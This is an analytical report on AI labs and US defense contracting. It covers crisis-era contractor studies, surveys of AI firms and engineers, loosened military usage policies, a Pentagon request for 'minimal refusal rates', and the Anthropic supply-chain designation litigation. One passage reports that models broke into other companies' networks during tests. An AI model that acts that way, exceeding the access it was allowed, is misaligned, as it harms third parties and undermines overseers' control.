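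### Contractors in the 2008 financial crisis

Jim Goldman's *Government as Customer of Last Resort* (2020) comes closest to a statistical test of whether defense work protects companies in a downturn. Goldman, a finance professor at McGill University, studied the crisis of 2008 and 2009, which cut many companies' sales and their access to credit at the same time. An AI lab that lost both customers and investors would be in a similar position. He treated the crisis as a natural experiment because comparable companies with and without federal contracts went through the same banking collapse, but the contractors had a customer that kept buying.

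By 2009, the contractors' market value was 15% higher than that of similar firms. They also spent 18% more on buildings and equipment and received 26% more bank credit.

These percentages are gaps between two groups, not growth rates. Suppose two similar companies were each worth $1 billion before the crisis, and the one without federal contracts fell to $600 million. With a 15% gap, the contractor would be worth $690 million, so it would still have lost nearly a third of its value.

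The benefits also reached neighboring firms. Goldman estimates that an average amount of government purchases reduced local job losses by 35% in retail and by 48% in industries that supply contractors. The effect was strongest in areas with a lot of idle labor and capacity, which gives politicians a reason to keep buying during a recession. They would have less reason to buy from an AI lab, because it employs few people for its size.

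Goldman's estimates show that having a government customer helped, but they don't show that firms that lost private customers sought government ones. To test that, a researcher would need to take companies that had no federal contracts before the slump and check whether those that lost the most private business were more likely to bid for government work.

### Existing suppliers and new ones

*Demand Shock, Liquidity Management, and Firm Growth during the Financial Crisis* (Maksimovic, Tham and Yook, 2015) compares US listed companies whose largest customer was the government with those whose largest customer was another company. All of them made at least 10% of their sales to a single customer. The study classifies firms by their customers in 2006 and follows them through the crisis, so a company that first won government work in 2008 doesn't count as a government supplier. This was deliberate,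 because a company that can win a new customer during a crisis may simply be better run.

The main results are for companies without a credit rating, which usually find it harder to borrow. The government suppliers among them averaged about $103 million in sales a quarter and made 47% of their sales to their largest customer.

During the crisis, these suppliers' sales grew faster than those of firms that mainly supplied companies. They also gained market share and cut their spending on buildings and equipment by less. The pattern didn't appear when Maksimovic and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons for calmer years, so the crisis probably caused it. The US government was also raising its spending to fight the recession, so the result shows what happens when private demand falls and public demand rises. Both can fall together, as they did for the chip industry in 1975.

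The two studies differ on borrowing. Goldman found that contractors received more bank credit than similar firms, whereas Maksimovic and colleagues found that government suppliers had no advantage in long-term borrowing. Short-term debt rose by about 19% of a quarter's sales at companies that supplied other businesses, compared with 5% at government suppliers. Some of the difference between the studies may come from the reasons firms borrow. A company with unsold goods piling up needs a loan to get by, so a rise in debt isn't always a sign that banks trust it. The studies also used different comparison firms.

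Newer research supports Goldman on this point. Di Giovanni, García-Santana and colleagues (2025) found that government contracts eased Spanish companies' borrowing limits and had lasting effects on their growth.

The disagreement matters most for a lab that has lost funding rather than sales. Both US studies suggest that government customers soften a fall in sales. The evidence that they help a firm attract long-term money is weaker, and a lab needs that money when investors stop paying for data centers. By the end of the crisis, the government suppliers that Maksimovic and colleagues studied had plenty of orders, but in their annual reports they increasingly reported delaying investments because they couldn't finance them.

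The same study offers indirect evidence on whether firms switched from private customers to the government during the crisis. Maksimovic and colleagues found nearly the same results when they sorted the companies afresh each year instead of fixing the groups in 2006, which they attribute to long-lasting customer relationships. If many firms had switched, the yearly sorting would probably have made more difference. Only 2.7% of the unrated firms had both a company and a government agency among their major customers in 2006, so few were in a position to shift sales from one to the other.

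This is weak evidence against a turn to government, because the 10% threshold misses its early stages. A company that responded to the crisis by winning a contract worth 3% of its sales wouldn't count as a government supplier.

Earlier research cited by Maksimovic and colleagues found that government suppliers normally invest less and grow more slowly than other firms. They suggest that selling to the government is a kind of insurance, in which a firm gives up some growth in good years for protection in bad ones. If so, a cautious lab would take on military customers before a downturn, as Skydio did. But firms that were already growing slowly may be more likely to choose government work.

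### When the government stops buying

Portugal's experience shows how much this protection depends on the government's finances. During the European debt crisis of 2010 and 2011, Portugal had trouble borrowing and cut its purchases from companies by 4.3% of GDP. To study the effects of these cuts, Bonfim, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) matched records of public contracts with company accounts and bank loans in *Fiscal Policy and Credit Supply in a Crisis*.

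After the cuts, the contractors' output fell steeply, and their bad loans rose almost sixfold over the following years. They hadn't been especially dependent on the government, which had accounted for 18% of their sales. Companies with no public contracts also suffered, because banks that had lent heavily to contractors lent less to other borrowers. Those companies replaced only about 42% of the lost credit by borrowing from other banks.

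The effect on lending came mostly from construction firms, which Portugal had employed on a far larger scale than the Pentagon employs AI labs. The US is also far from Portugal's position in 2010. But the study shows that government contracts, which are usually said to reassure lenders, can also expose them to losses. Banks had considered the Portuguese contractors safe enough to lend them the equivalent of 75% of the banks' own equity, and the losses came from the government business that had made the contractors attractive.

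A government can also drop a supplier without cutting its total spending. Dou, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Customer Capital*, used detailed records of US federal contracts to estimate a model of how agencies choose among bidders. They found that a firm's ideological alignment significantly affects its income from federal contracts. The estimate depends on the model describing bidding accurately, and it covers ordinary procurement as well as disputes like Anthropic's. If the finding holds for AI labs, their military income would be less exposed to recessions than their commercial income but more exposed to elections.

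### Air Force awards to small businesses

How the military offers money may affect whether a firm becomes dependent on it. From 2018, the US Air Force ran two kinds of competition for small-business research awards side by side. In a conventional competition, the Air Force specified the technology it wanted. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* gives the example of a competition to "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials." In an open competition, a firm could propose any technology that it thought the Air Force might use.

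*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studies how winning each kind of award affected firms. It compares firms that scored just above the cutoff for winning with firms that scored just below it. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because the Air Force tries to pick the best companies, and those would probably do better even without an award. If the Air Force funds every proposal that scores at least 80 (an invented number), then a firm that scored 81 and one that scored 79 are probably about equally good, so any large difference in their later success is likely to come from the award.

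The study compared firms just above and just below the award cutoff within each competition, so it didn't compare a battery company with a software company. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, is more convincing than matching contractors with firms that look similar, but it measures the effect of an award only for firms near the cutoff. An excellent company that would have won easily might gain much less from an award.

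Winning an open award made a firm more likely to attract venture capital, to patent, and to win later defense contracts outside the small-business program. Howell and colleagues treat those later contracts as a sign that the military had adopted the technology. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, but Howell and colleagues reported in an early version of the study that they raised a firm's chances of winning more awards from the same program.

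Winning an open competition helped firms find investors and other work, while winning a conventional one mainly led to more of the same awards. Open competitions may also have attracted different companies, such as younger ones, but Howell and colleagues present evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. Even in conventional competitions, winning increased innovation when the Air Force had described what it wanted less narrowly.

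SBTC (2022), a trade group for small technology companies, objected that the study didn't compare the open awards with the successful traditional program. This objection is hard to accept as stated, since the study compares the open awards with conventional ones the Air Force offered at the same time. But the open awards were new, and a technology can take many years to reach the military. *Small Business Research Programs* (2022), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, credits the new process with success in some areas.

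The labs' 2025 agreements look more like open awards, because the labs offered to adapt commercial models they already had. Teknowledge's DARPA contract, which didn't pay for translating its tool into the language General Motors wanted, was closer to a conventional award. A lab that built a special model for one weapons program would be more likely to end up depending on further Pentagon orders than one that sold the Pentagon its ordinary model.

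The venture capital result is the most relevant to a lab that has lost its investors, but it comes from a period when investors had money. The 2022 version of *Opening up Military Innovation* used records from 2003 to 2019, before the venture slump that began in 2022. If an award helps a start-up by making it stand out to funds that are looking for companies to back, it may do little when funds have stopped investing.

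Evidence from Brazil also suggests that firms can take government work without becoming confined to it. *Procuring Firm Growth* (Ferraz, Finan and Szerman, 2015) combined employment records for all formally registered firms with federal contracts from 2004 to 2010. Winning at least one contract in a quarter raised a firm's growth by 2.2 percentage points in that quarter, and the effects lasted well beyond the contract's end. The firms won more government auctions afterward, but they also entered other markets.

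### Whose money pays for the research

A lab might hope that the Pentagon would pay for research that investors no longer want to fund. Economists have asked the related question of whether public research money replaces private spending or increases it. A government grant "crowds out" private money if a company uses it for work it would have paid for anyway, and "crowds in" private money if the company responds by spending more of its own.

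Belenzon and Cioaca (2025), in *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, matched $4.2 trillion of federal contracts to US listed companies and found that firms with research contracts increased their own scientific research, an effect called crowding in. They argue that a research contract often carries an implicit promise that the firm can receive the production contract without competing for it if it demonstrates a strong technology, so the firm invests its own money to improve its chances.

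Comparing firms with and without research contracts wouldn't prove that the contracts increase research, since agencies may choose companies that are already expanding theirs. In an earlier version of the paper, *Buyers of First Resort* (2022), Belenzon and Cioaca addressed this problem by using changes in government funding that individual firms didn't cause, such as unexpected extra money for an agency and the shift in federal priorities after the Cold War. Their sample covered 4,520 firms between 1980 and 2015. They measured scientific research by counting publications, which is a poor measure for companies that keep their results to themselves.

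Belenzon and Cioaca also found that the effect weakened over time as the government increasingly awarded research and production contracts separately. The Pentagon's prototype agreements with AI labs link research and production again, because a successful prototype can lead to production work without another competition. We therefore expect labs to spend some of their own money on military prototypes.

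Crowding in is good for the Pentagon but difficult for a lab in a funding crisis. If it is the normal response, a research contract costs the company money at first and rewards it later only if it wins the production contract. A rich lab can afford this, but a lab that signs because it is running out of cash may be unable to make the investment needed to win the larger contract.

Most of Belenzon and Cioaca's evidence comes from within the US. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual French firms. Governments may give more research money to industries that are already doing well, or to ones in trouble, and either would distort the result. To avoid this, the researchers used predicted changes in defense research spending, which depend more on military needs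 than on how any one industry is doing.

In the 2019 version of their paper, Moretti and colleagues found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research. A summary of that version by the Washington think tank ITIF (2019) puts the increase at 4.3% for defense research.

For example, if the government pays for $1 billion of an industry's research each year and companies pay for $4 billion, a 10% increase in government funding, or $100 million, would lead companies to add $200 million to $240 million of their own. At the lower rate for defense research, they would add $172 million. In either case, companies would spend about two dollars more for each extra dollar of government funding.

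The same formula gives absurd results for AI. Suppose companies spend $100 billion a year on AI research and the government pays them for $1 billion of it. An extra $100 million from the government would then bring in $5 billion to $6 billion of private money, or $50 to $60 for every public dollar. No lab would respond like that to a modest Pentagon contract. The estimate is an average across industries where private money makes up a smaller share of research spending, so it can't be applied to AI.

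Crowding in seems to conflict with the finding that government suppliers generally invest less than other firms, including in research. What the government buys may explain the difference. A firm has little reason to do research if it sells uniforms or office furniture, but a strong one if it hopes a research contract will lead to production. Moretti and colleagues also measure total private research in an industry, which can rise even if many government suppliers in it do very little.

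### Why AI labs may respond differently

The firms in these studies differ from the leading labs most in size. The average unrated government supplier in the crisis study had sales of roughly $400 million a year, nearly half of them to its largest customer. A $200 million agreement would make up a far smaller share of sales at a lab of Anthropic's size, so it couldn't protect the lab's sales as government orders protected those suppliers' sales. The estimates fit a lab with a few hundred million dollars in revenue much better.

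When orders fall, a manufacturer can buy fewer raw materials, but an AI lab still owes its minimum payments for computing. Government orders that would keep a manufacturer in business might therefore not be enough for a lab that lost the same share of its sales.

A small AI company could also respond more strongly to a downturn than these studies suggest, because it can adapt a model for the Pentagon more easily than a manufacturer can refit a factory. If approved servers and clearances became easier to get, labs might switch to government customers more readily in a slump than firms did in 2008.

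Researchers would have trouble detecting that switch in data like those Maksimovic and colleagues used. US accounting rules generally require a listed company to disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of its sales. At Anthropic's third-quarter sales rate, that threshold would be about $6.8 billion a year, more than the $5.8 billion that nine AI companies together had earmarked for defense work. Anthropic could therefore become one of the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers and still count as having no major government customer under this rule.

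## Surveys and interviews with AI companies and their staff

To learn why a company took a defense contract or turned one down, researchers have asked the executives who make such decisions and the engineers who would do the work, since sales records don't show the reasons.

### What companies want from the Pentagon

The most detailed study of companies is *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a doctoral thesis by Andrew Bowne, a military lawyer. Bowne invited 370 US-based companies whose AI products might have a military use to take a survey. At 111 of them, someone who knew how the company made business decisions completed it. He then interviewed 15 of these people, including seven chief executives, about the reasons for their views. He was writing about the interviews by February 2021, so the answers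 are more than five years old.

About 84% of the companies counted as small businesses under federal contracting rules, and only 11 had publicly traded shares. The companies are much more like the small lab with $500 million in revenue, or an even smaller company, than like Anthropic.

About 79% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that the Pentagon was an attractive customer, and only 6% that working with it might hurt their business. But they disliked the way it buys. Three quarters agreed that competing for a Pentagon contract took more time and trouble than competing for a commercial one, and only about 5% agreed even somewhat that commercial buyers should copy its methods.

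The sample probably makes companies look more interested in military work than they are. Bowne chose companies with something to sell to the military, relied on volunteers, and told them he worked for the Pentagon. A quarter of the companies that answered already earned at least 70% of their revenue from the Pentagon. Bowne warns against applying the results to the whole industry.

He also asked companies what influenced their decisions to work with the Pentagon or stay away, letting them choose as many answers as they liked. The table shows some of their choices.

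| Reason to work with the Pentagon | Share | Reason to stay away | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to national security | 71% | Lengthy process | 68% |
| Challenging projects | 71% | Complex process | 60% |
| Patriotism | 70% | Intellectual property concerns | 35% |
| Funding | 59% | Uncertain budget | 32% |
| Profitability | 57% | Too costly | 23% |
| Budget certainty | 46% | Public perception | 12% |
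| Favorable intellectual property terms | 25% | Ethical concerns | 8% |

Patriotism ranked well ahead of profit in the survey, but in the interviews revenue and profit were the only attraction that all 15 people mentioned. Survey respondents may have overstated their patriotism because it is an easy answer to give, particularly to a military lawyer. Some interviewees valued a contract mostly for the commercial sales it would bring. An executive at a large software company said a Pentagon contract was worth more than an equally large one with a retailer, because it showed other customers that the product was secure. That gives a lab a reason to sign even a small defense contract, whether the commercial market is strong or weak.

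One company came close to the forecasters' argument in a written comment, saying that the Pentagon was much slower than commercial customers but tended to be stable, whereas "Commercial opportunities follow economic trends". Nearly half of companies listed budget certainty as an attraction, but almost a third listed an uncertain budget as a reason to stay away from the Pentagon.

Bowne also asked which conditions would rule out a contract. Of those who answered, 54% said they would not accept a wait of more than six months for funding after submitting a proposal. Start-ups told him their money would not last that long, and one interviewee's company had waited about two years for a decision on a proposal.

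Slightly more companies, 55%, would refuse a contract that gave the government "unlimited rights" to their software, which would let it change the software and pass it to anyone, including a competitor. Under the Pentagon's standard rules, its rights depend largely on whether it paid for the development. A lab that built its model with private money is therefore less likely to have to grant unlimited rights than a start-up that develops one under contract, though training the model further on military data can make this distinction less clear. The companies preferred other transaction agreements partly because they could negotiate these terms. A lab that badly needed the contract would have less bargaining power.

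Ethics mattered much less to these companies. About 65% were at least somewhat comfortable with the Pentagon using their products for lethal purposes, and 11% were uncomfortable. No interviewee called ethics an absolute deal-breaker for their company, although several from start-ups said they wouldn't supply technology for lethal use. An executive at a large company compared its products to cars, which the company would happily sell to the military, but said tanks were "probably a different thing".

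Some interviewees treated ethics as a commercial matter because they expected lethal uses to drive away other customers. That restraint on lethal uses would weaken if commercial sales fell, as in the earlier break-even calculation.

### What staff are willing to build

Engineers were more divided than executives. In *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed people with AI skills at US companies for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They emailed about 4,000 people between March and May 2020 and received 160 responses. Of those asked how they felt about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon, 38% were positive, nearly 40% neutral and the rest negative, including 7% who were extremely negative.

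In an experiment within the survey, each person read about one of five imaginary Pentagon contracts that their employer might bid for, and said whether they would work on it. When the contract was for predicting extreme weather to help US disaster relief, 18 of 21 people were willing. When it was for augmented-reality headsets to make US soldiers more effective in battle, much like those the Army ordered from Microsoft, 8 of 19 were. People were also less willing to improve the Pentagon's office operations than to help with disasters, so they were attracted by a good cause as well as put off by weapons.

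The groups were so small that one changed answer would have moved a result by about five percentage points. But a larger survey by the research institute RAND also found that how AI would be used mattered a great deal. RAND questioned 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021 (ExecutiveGov, 2022). The sample included staff at defense contractors, and two Pentagon offices paid for the work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*.

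CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* notes that RAND asked whether people were comfortable with a use of AI, while Aiken and colleagues asked whether they would work on it. An engineer might accept that the Army needs a targeting system and still not want to build one. The two surveys' results are therefore not on the same scale, and the table shows only a broad pattern.

| Proposed use | Who answered | Result |
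|---|---|---|
| Predicting weather for US disaster relief | AI professionals (Aiken and colleagues) | 86% willing to work on it |
| Headsets for US soldiers in battle | AI professionals (Aiken and colleagues) | 42% willing to work on it |
| Improving battlefield supply chains | Software engineers (RAND) | Large majority comfortable |
| Lethal purposes in general | AI companies (Bowne) | 65% at least somewhat comfortable |
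| Lethal force by AI without supervision | Software engineers (RAND) | 71% uncomfortable |

Few engineers would object if the imaginary lab Tern helped the Army plan supply shipments. They might object if the Army later wanted the same model to choose targets, but by then the lab would have an income to protect. A former Pentagon official described this temptation to Hays (2024), in *The new 'land grab' for AI companies, from Meta to OpenAI*: "Once you get in, you want to expand." The official said some companies try to stay out of the process of attacking an enemy, but their reluctance can fade when enough money is on offer.

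The low response rates are a serious weakness. Only 4% of the people Aiken and colleagues contacted replied, and about 1% of those RAND contacted did. People who detest the military may have been especially eager to answer, or may have deleted the invitation, and the surveys can't show which.

### What staff have done

Protests also indicate what staff will accept. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter telling their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war." They objected to Project Maven, for which Google had an 18-month contract to develop software that identifies objects in images. Employees also staged a walkout, and several resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract or support the use of AI in weapons.

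Microsoft employees made a similar demand the same year, asking the company to drop its bid for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, publicly defended working with the military, and the company won the contract in October 2019. Both groups of employees had skills that other employers wanted, so a strong job market did not guarantee success.

Employees at AI companies again wrote letters about military work in 2026. Google and OpenAI both signed agreements for classified networks that spring, so the letters did not lead to another withdrawal like Google's from Project Maven.

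Open protest may be a poor measure of resistance. Aiken and colleagues asked people what they would do if their employer bid for the imaginary contract. Across all five versions, 36% would ask to join the project, 24% would do nothing and 20% would avoid working on it. Very few considered resigning or protesting in public. If enough good engineers quietly avoid a project, it may suffer even if no one protests openly.

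Job candidates can also turn a company down over defense work. One start-up told Bowne that it had lost 12 candidates after telling them about a small Pentagon research award. It also had trouble raising money from venture investors because of the award, and it closed in December 2019. Another company said its main difficulty with defense projects was that its employees didn't want to work on them.

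### Would layoffs weaken the staff?

Hays reports that layoffs at technology companies after the pandemic had "a chilling effect on employee protests" and gave employers more freedom to pursue military business. This is plausible, since people who fear for their jobs have more to lose by objecting. But the article has no figures to support this claim, such as the number of protests before and after the layoffs.

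Opinion in the industry was changing at the same time. An investor told Hays that executives had become more willing to take defense work after the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published an essay describing such work as a service to the country. The war in Ukraine may have made some employees more willing too. Staff may have protested less because they were frightened or because they had come to agree with their employers, and a lab's managers could easily mistake one for the other.

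Comparing companies that took on similar military work would help separate these explanations. If layoffs discourage staff from protesting, protests should have become rarer at the companies that cut the most jobs. Researchers could also repeat the CSET experiment and vary the job market as well as the contract, telling some engineers that rival labs were hiring and others that they were not.

The kind of downturn matters too. In a shakeout, unlike in a general slump, strong labs would still be hiring, so the best engineers at a weak lab could leave. The weak lab would therefore be the least able to keep staff who objected to defense work, even though it would have the most reason to want the Pentagon's money.

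Staff may also get support from outside the company, which layoffs wouldn't remove. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 53% of 1,976 US adults surveyed said companies should have the right to keep their AI out of uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. That is a narrow majority, and it doesn't show that people would stop buying from a lab that gave up its limits.

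### How far to trust the answers

Neither Bowne nor Aiken and colleagues asked what people would do if their company lost a third of its sales or couldn't raise money. Aiken and colleagues did their survey in the first months of the pandemic, when many Americans were losing their jobs, but most of their respondents worked for companies with more than 10,000 employees and probably had safer jobs than most Americans. RAND surveyed engineers as the technology industry was entering a boom. All three surveys came before the invasion of Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT, and Anthropic did not yet exist when Aiken and colleagues did theirs.

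The answers about practical obstacles are the most likely to stay true in a downturn. A company with four months of cash can't wait six months for a payment, whatever it thinks of the military. Answers about ethics are less reliable, because respondents give up nothing by refusing a contract in a survey. The engineers who said they would avoid a battlefield project were assuming that their employer had other work for them.

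## Contracts and usage policies: what happened to safety limits

Usage policies and contracts show what companies refused or accepted, while surveys record what people at those companies say they would refuse. Because the policies and contracts are dated, we can compare them with how each company's business was doing at the time.

### Policies that changed in good years

Between early 2024 and early 2026, four companies loosened their rules on military use. None of them was losing customers when it did so.

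| Date | Company | Change | Likely reasons other than a downturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept a rule against developing weapons | Cybersecurity work with DARPA; Microsoft's military cloud business |
| November 2024 | Meta | Exempted US defense agencies and their contractors from its ban on military uses of its Llama models | News that researchers linked to China's military had adapted Llama |
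| February 2025 | Google | Dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms | Competition with China; rivals' earlier changes; a new administration |
| By early 2026 | Anthropic | Offered to give up most of its remaining limits on military use | Direct pressure from the Pentagon |

Hays attributes the changes of 2024 partly to fast-growing costs, which made AI companies feel they had to show a return. A downturn would add to that pressure, so Hays's explanation gives the forecasters some support. But in late 2024 companies were mostly still hoping for a return from military work, because the military was using generative AI mainly in small projects and tests.

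The labs' backers had a more immediate interest in military sales. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, had spent years getting its cloud service approved for military customers. Amazon, Anthropic's largest backer, already held tens of billions of dollars in government contracts. Each could sell a lab's models to the military alongside its own services only if the lab allowed it.

No single explanation fits every case. For example, OpenAI changed its policy a year before Donald Trump returned to office, so his administration can't have caused it. Each change probably also made the next one less likely to drive customers away, because offended customers have no reason to switch to rivals that have dropped the same rule.

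The large labs dropped most of their general bans on military work during a boom, so they would have fewer limits left to remove in a slump.

### What the 2025 agreements asked for

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The labs were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. Albon noted that the Pentagon didn't specify which missions the work would support.

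The contracts are more informative, although officials blacked out much of the text. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages that the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The labs agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses include logistics, intelligence, automated decisions and "warfighting".

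The Pentagon was buying engineers' help as well as software. All four agreements provide for the labs and the military to exchange information. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that engineers were "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing.

The labs were also expected to warn the Pentagon about future models. AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* quotes a passage saying that they could help the Pentagon understand the risks of coming systems and "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former OpenAI safety engineer, doubted that the labs were fit for this, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests. But the Pentagon has few other sources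 of information about unreleased models.

This kind of work can tie a lab to the military before the military has paid it much. Officers come to rely on particular engineers, and the engineers adapt their tools to what officers ask for. A lab might then find it hard to leave even if the Pentagon had paid it only $2 million, the amount on record for OpenAI's agreement.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

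A usage policy is a promise by the customer and doesn't change what the model will do. A lab can also train its model to decline certain requests, and the share of requests the model declines is its refusal rate.

The Pentagon wanted a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). The phrase appears in P00003, an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement. OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said the company had never agreed to such language. He said the document appeared to be an early draft and that the Pentagon had removed the clause after OpenAI rejected it.

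The government has given more than one account of whether the released files match the signed contract. A Justice Department lawyer at first confirmed that the text with the clause was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the real contract. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government agreed to a version of P00003 on February 6, 2026.

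Even OpenAI says the Pentagon asked for the clause, but whether OpenAI accepted it is still unsettled. OpenAI's sales were growing fast at the time, so it had little financial need to accept. If Evans is right, OpenAI struck out the clause, which a lab desperate for the contract might not have dared to do. If he is wrong, OpenAI accepted it without that financial pressure.

Wanting fewer refusals can be legitimate. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which can have good reasons to ask questions that a model shouldn't answer for everyone. But if a model almost never refuses, preventing misuse depends almost entirely on the usage policy, which a lab may be unable to enforce.

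### The two limits Anthropic kept

The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic couldn't read the military's prompts, and it couldn't alter the model or shut it down after delivery. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's usage policy "a purely contractual limit" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public account of the dispute.

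That policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person directing it. The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a danger at first. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, then awarded it the July 2025 agreement.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives military staff access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. This term lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, even one the lab's usage policy prohibits. Anthropic maintains that its Pentagon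 contracts never covered either of the two prohibited uses, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Better models could resolve his objection about weapons but would strengthen his objection about surveillance.

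Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the limits. The threats contradict each other, since they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

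Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3, under two laws. The designation relied on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

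### Two courts, two answers

Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company. The 2010 law in her case covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would do this. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

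Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public. She noted that they had kept negotiating with a company they portrayed as a saboteur, and that by April the government was discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model. Lin struck down the designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But she said the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

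The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the other designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. That description also applies to the models that replaced Claude.

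On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, and that the question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had argued that it had no remote switch, but the judges replied that it shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

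The two rulings disagree about the Pentagon's motive but not about the law. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in her case, but it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. If Lin is right about the motive, a lab that keeps its limits quietly might lose only the contract, but if the appeals court is right, the limits are enough to get a lab blacklisted.

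Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was about deliberate subversion. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates the same uncertainty for any technology company that sells to the military on its own terms.

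On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not answered by late November. Morse expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, including those that contractors run for it, but Lin's ruling allows other agencies to use Claude.

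### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon moved classified work off Claude without waiting for the courts. Michael told reporters that about 90% of that work had moved to other models by September 10 and that the Pentagon expected to finish by the end of the month. Work on Palantir's Maven system had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports Michael's claim that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster.

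Michael had a strong incentive to say that the move had gone well. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. But the official was complaining mainly about restrictions on those systems, such as not being able to build agents, rather than about the models.

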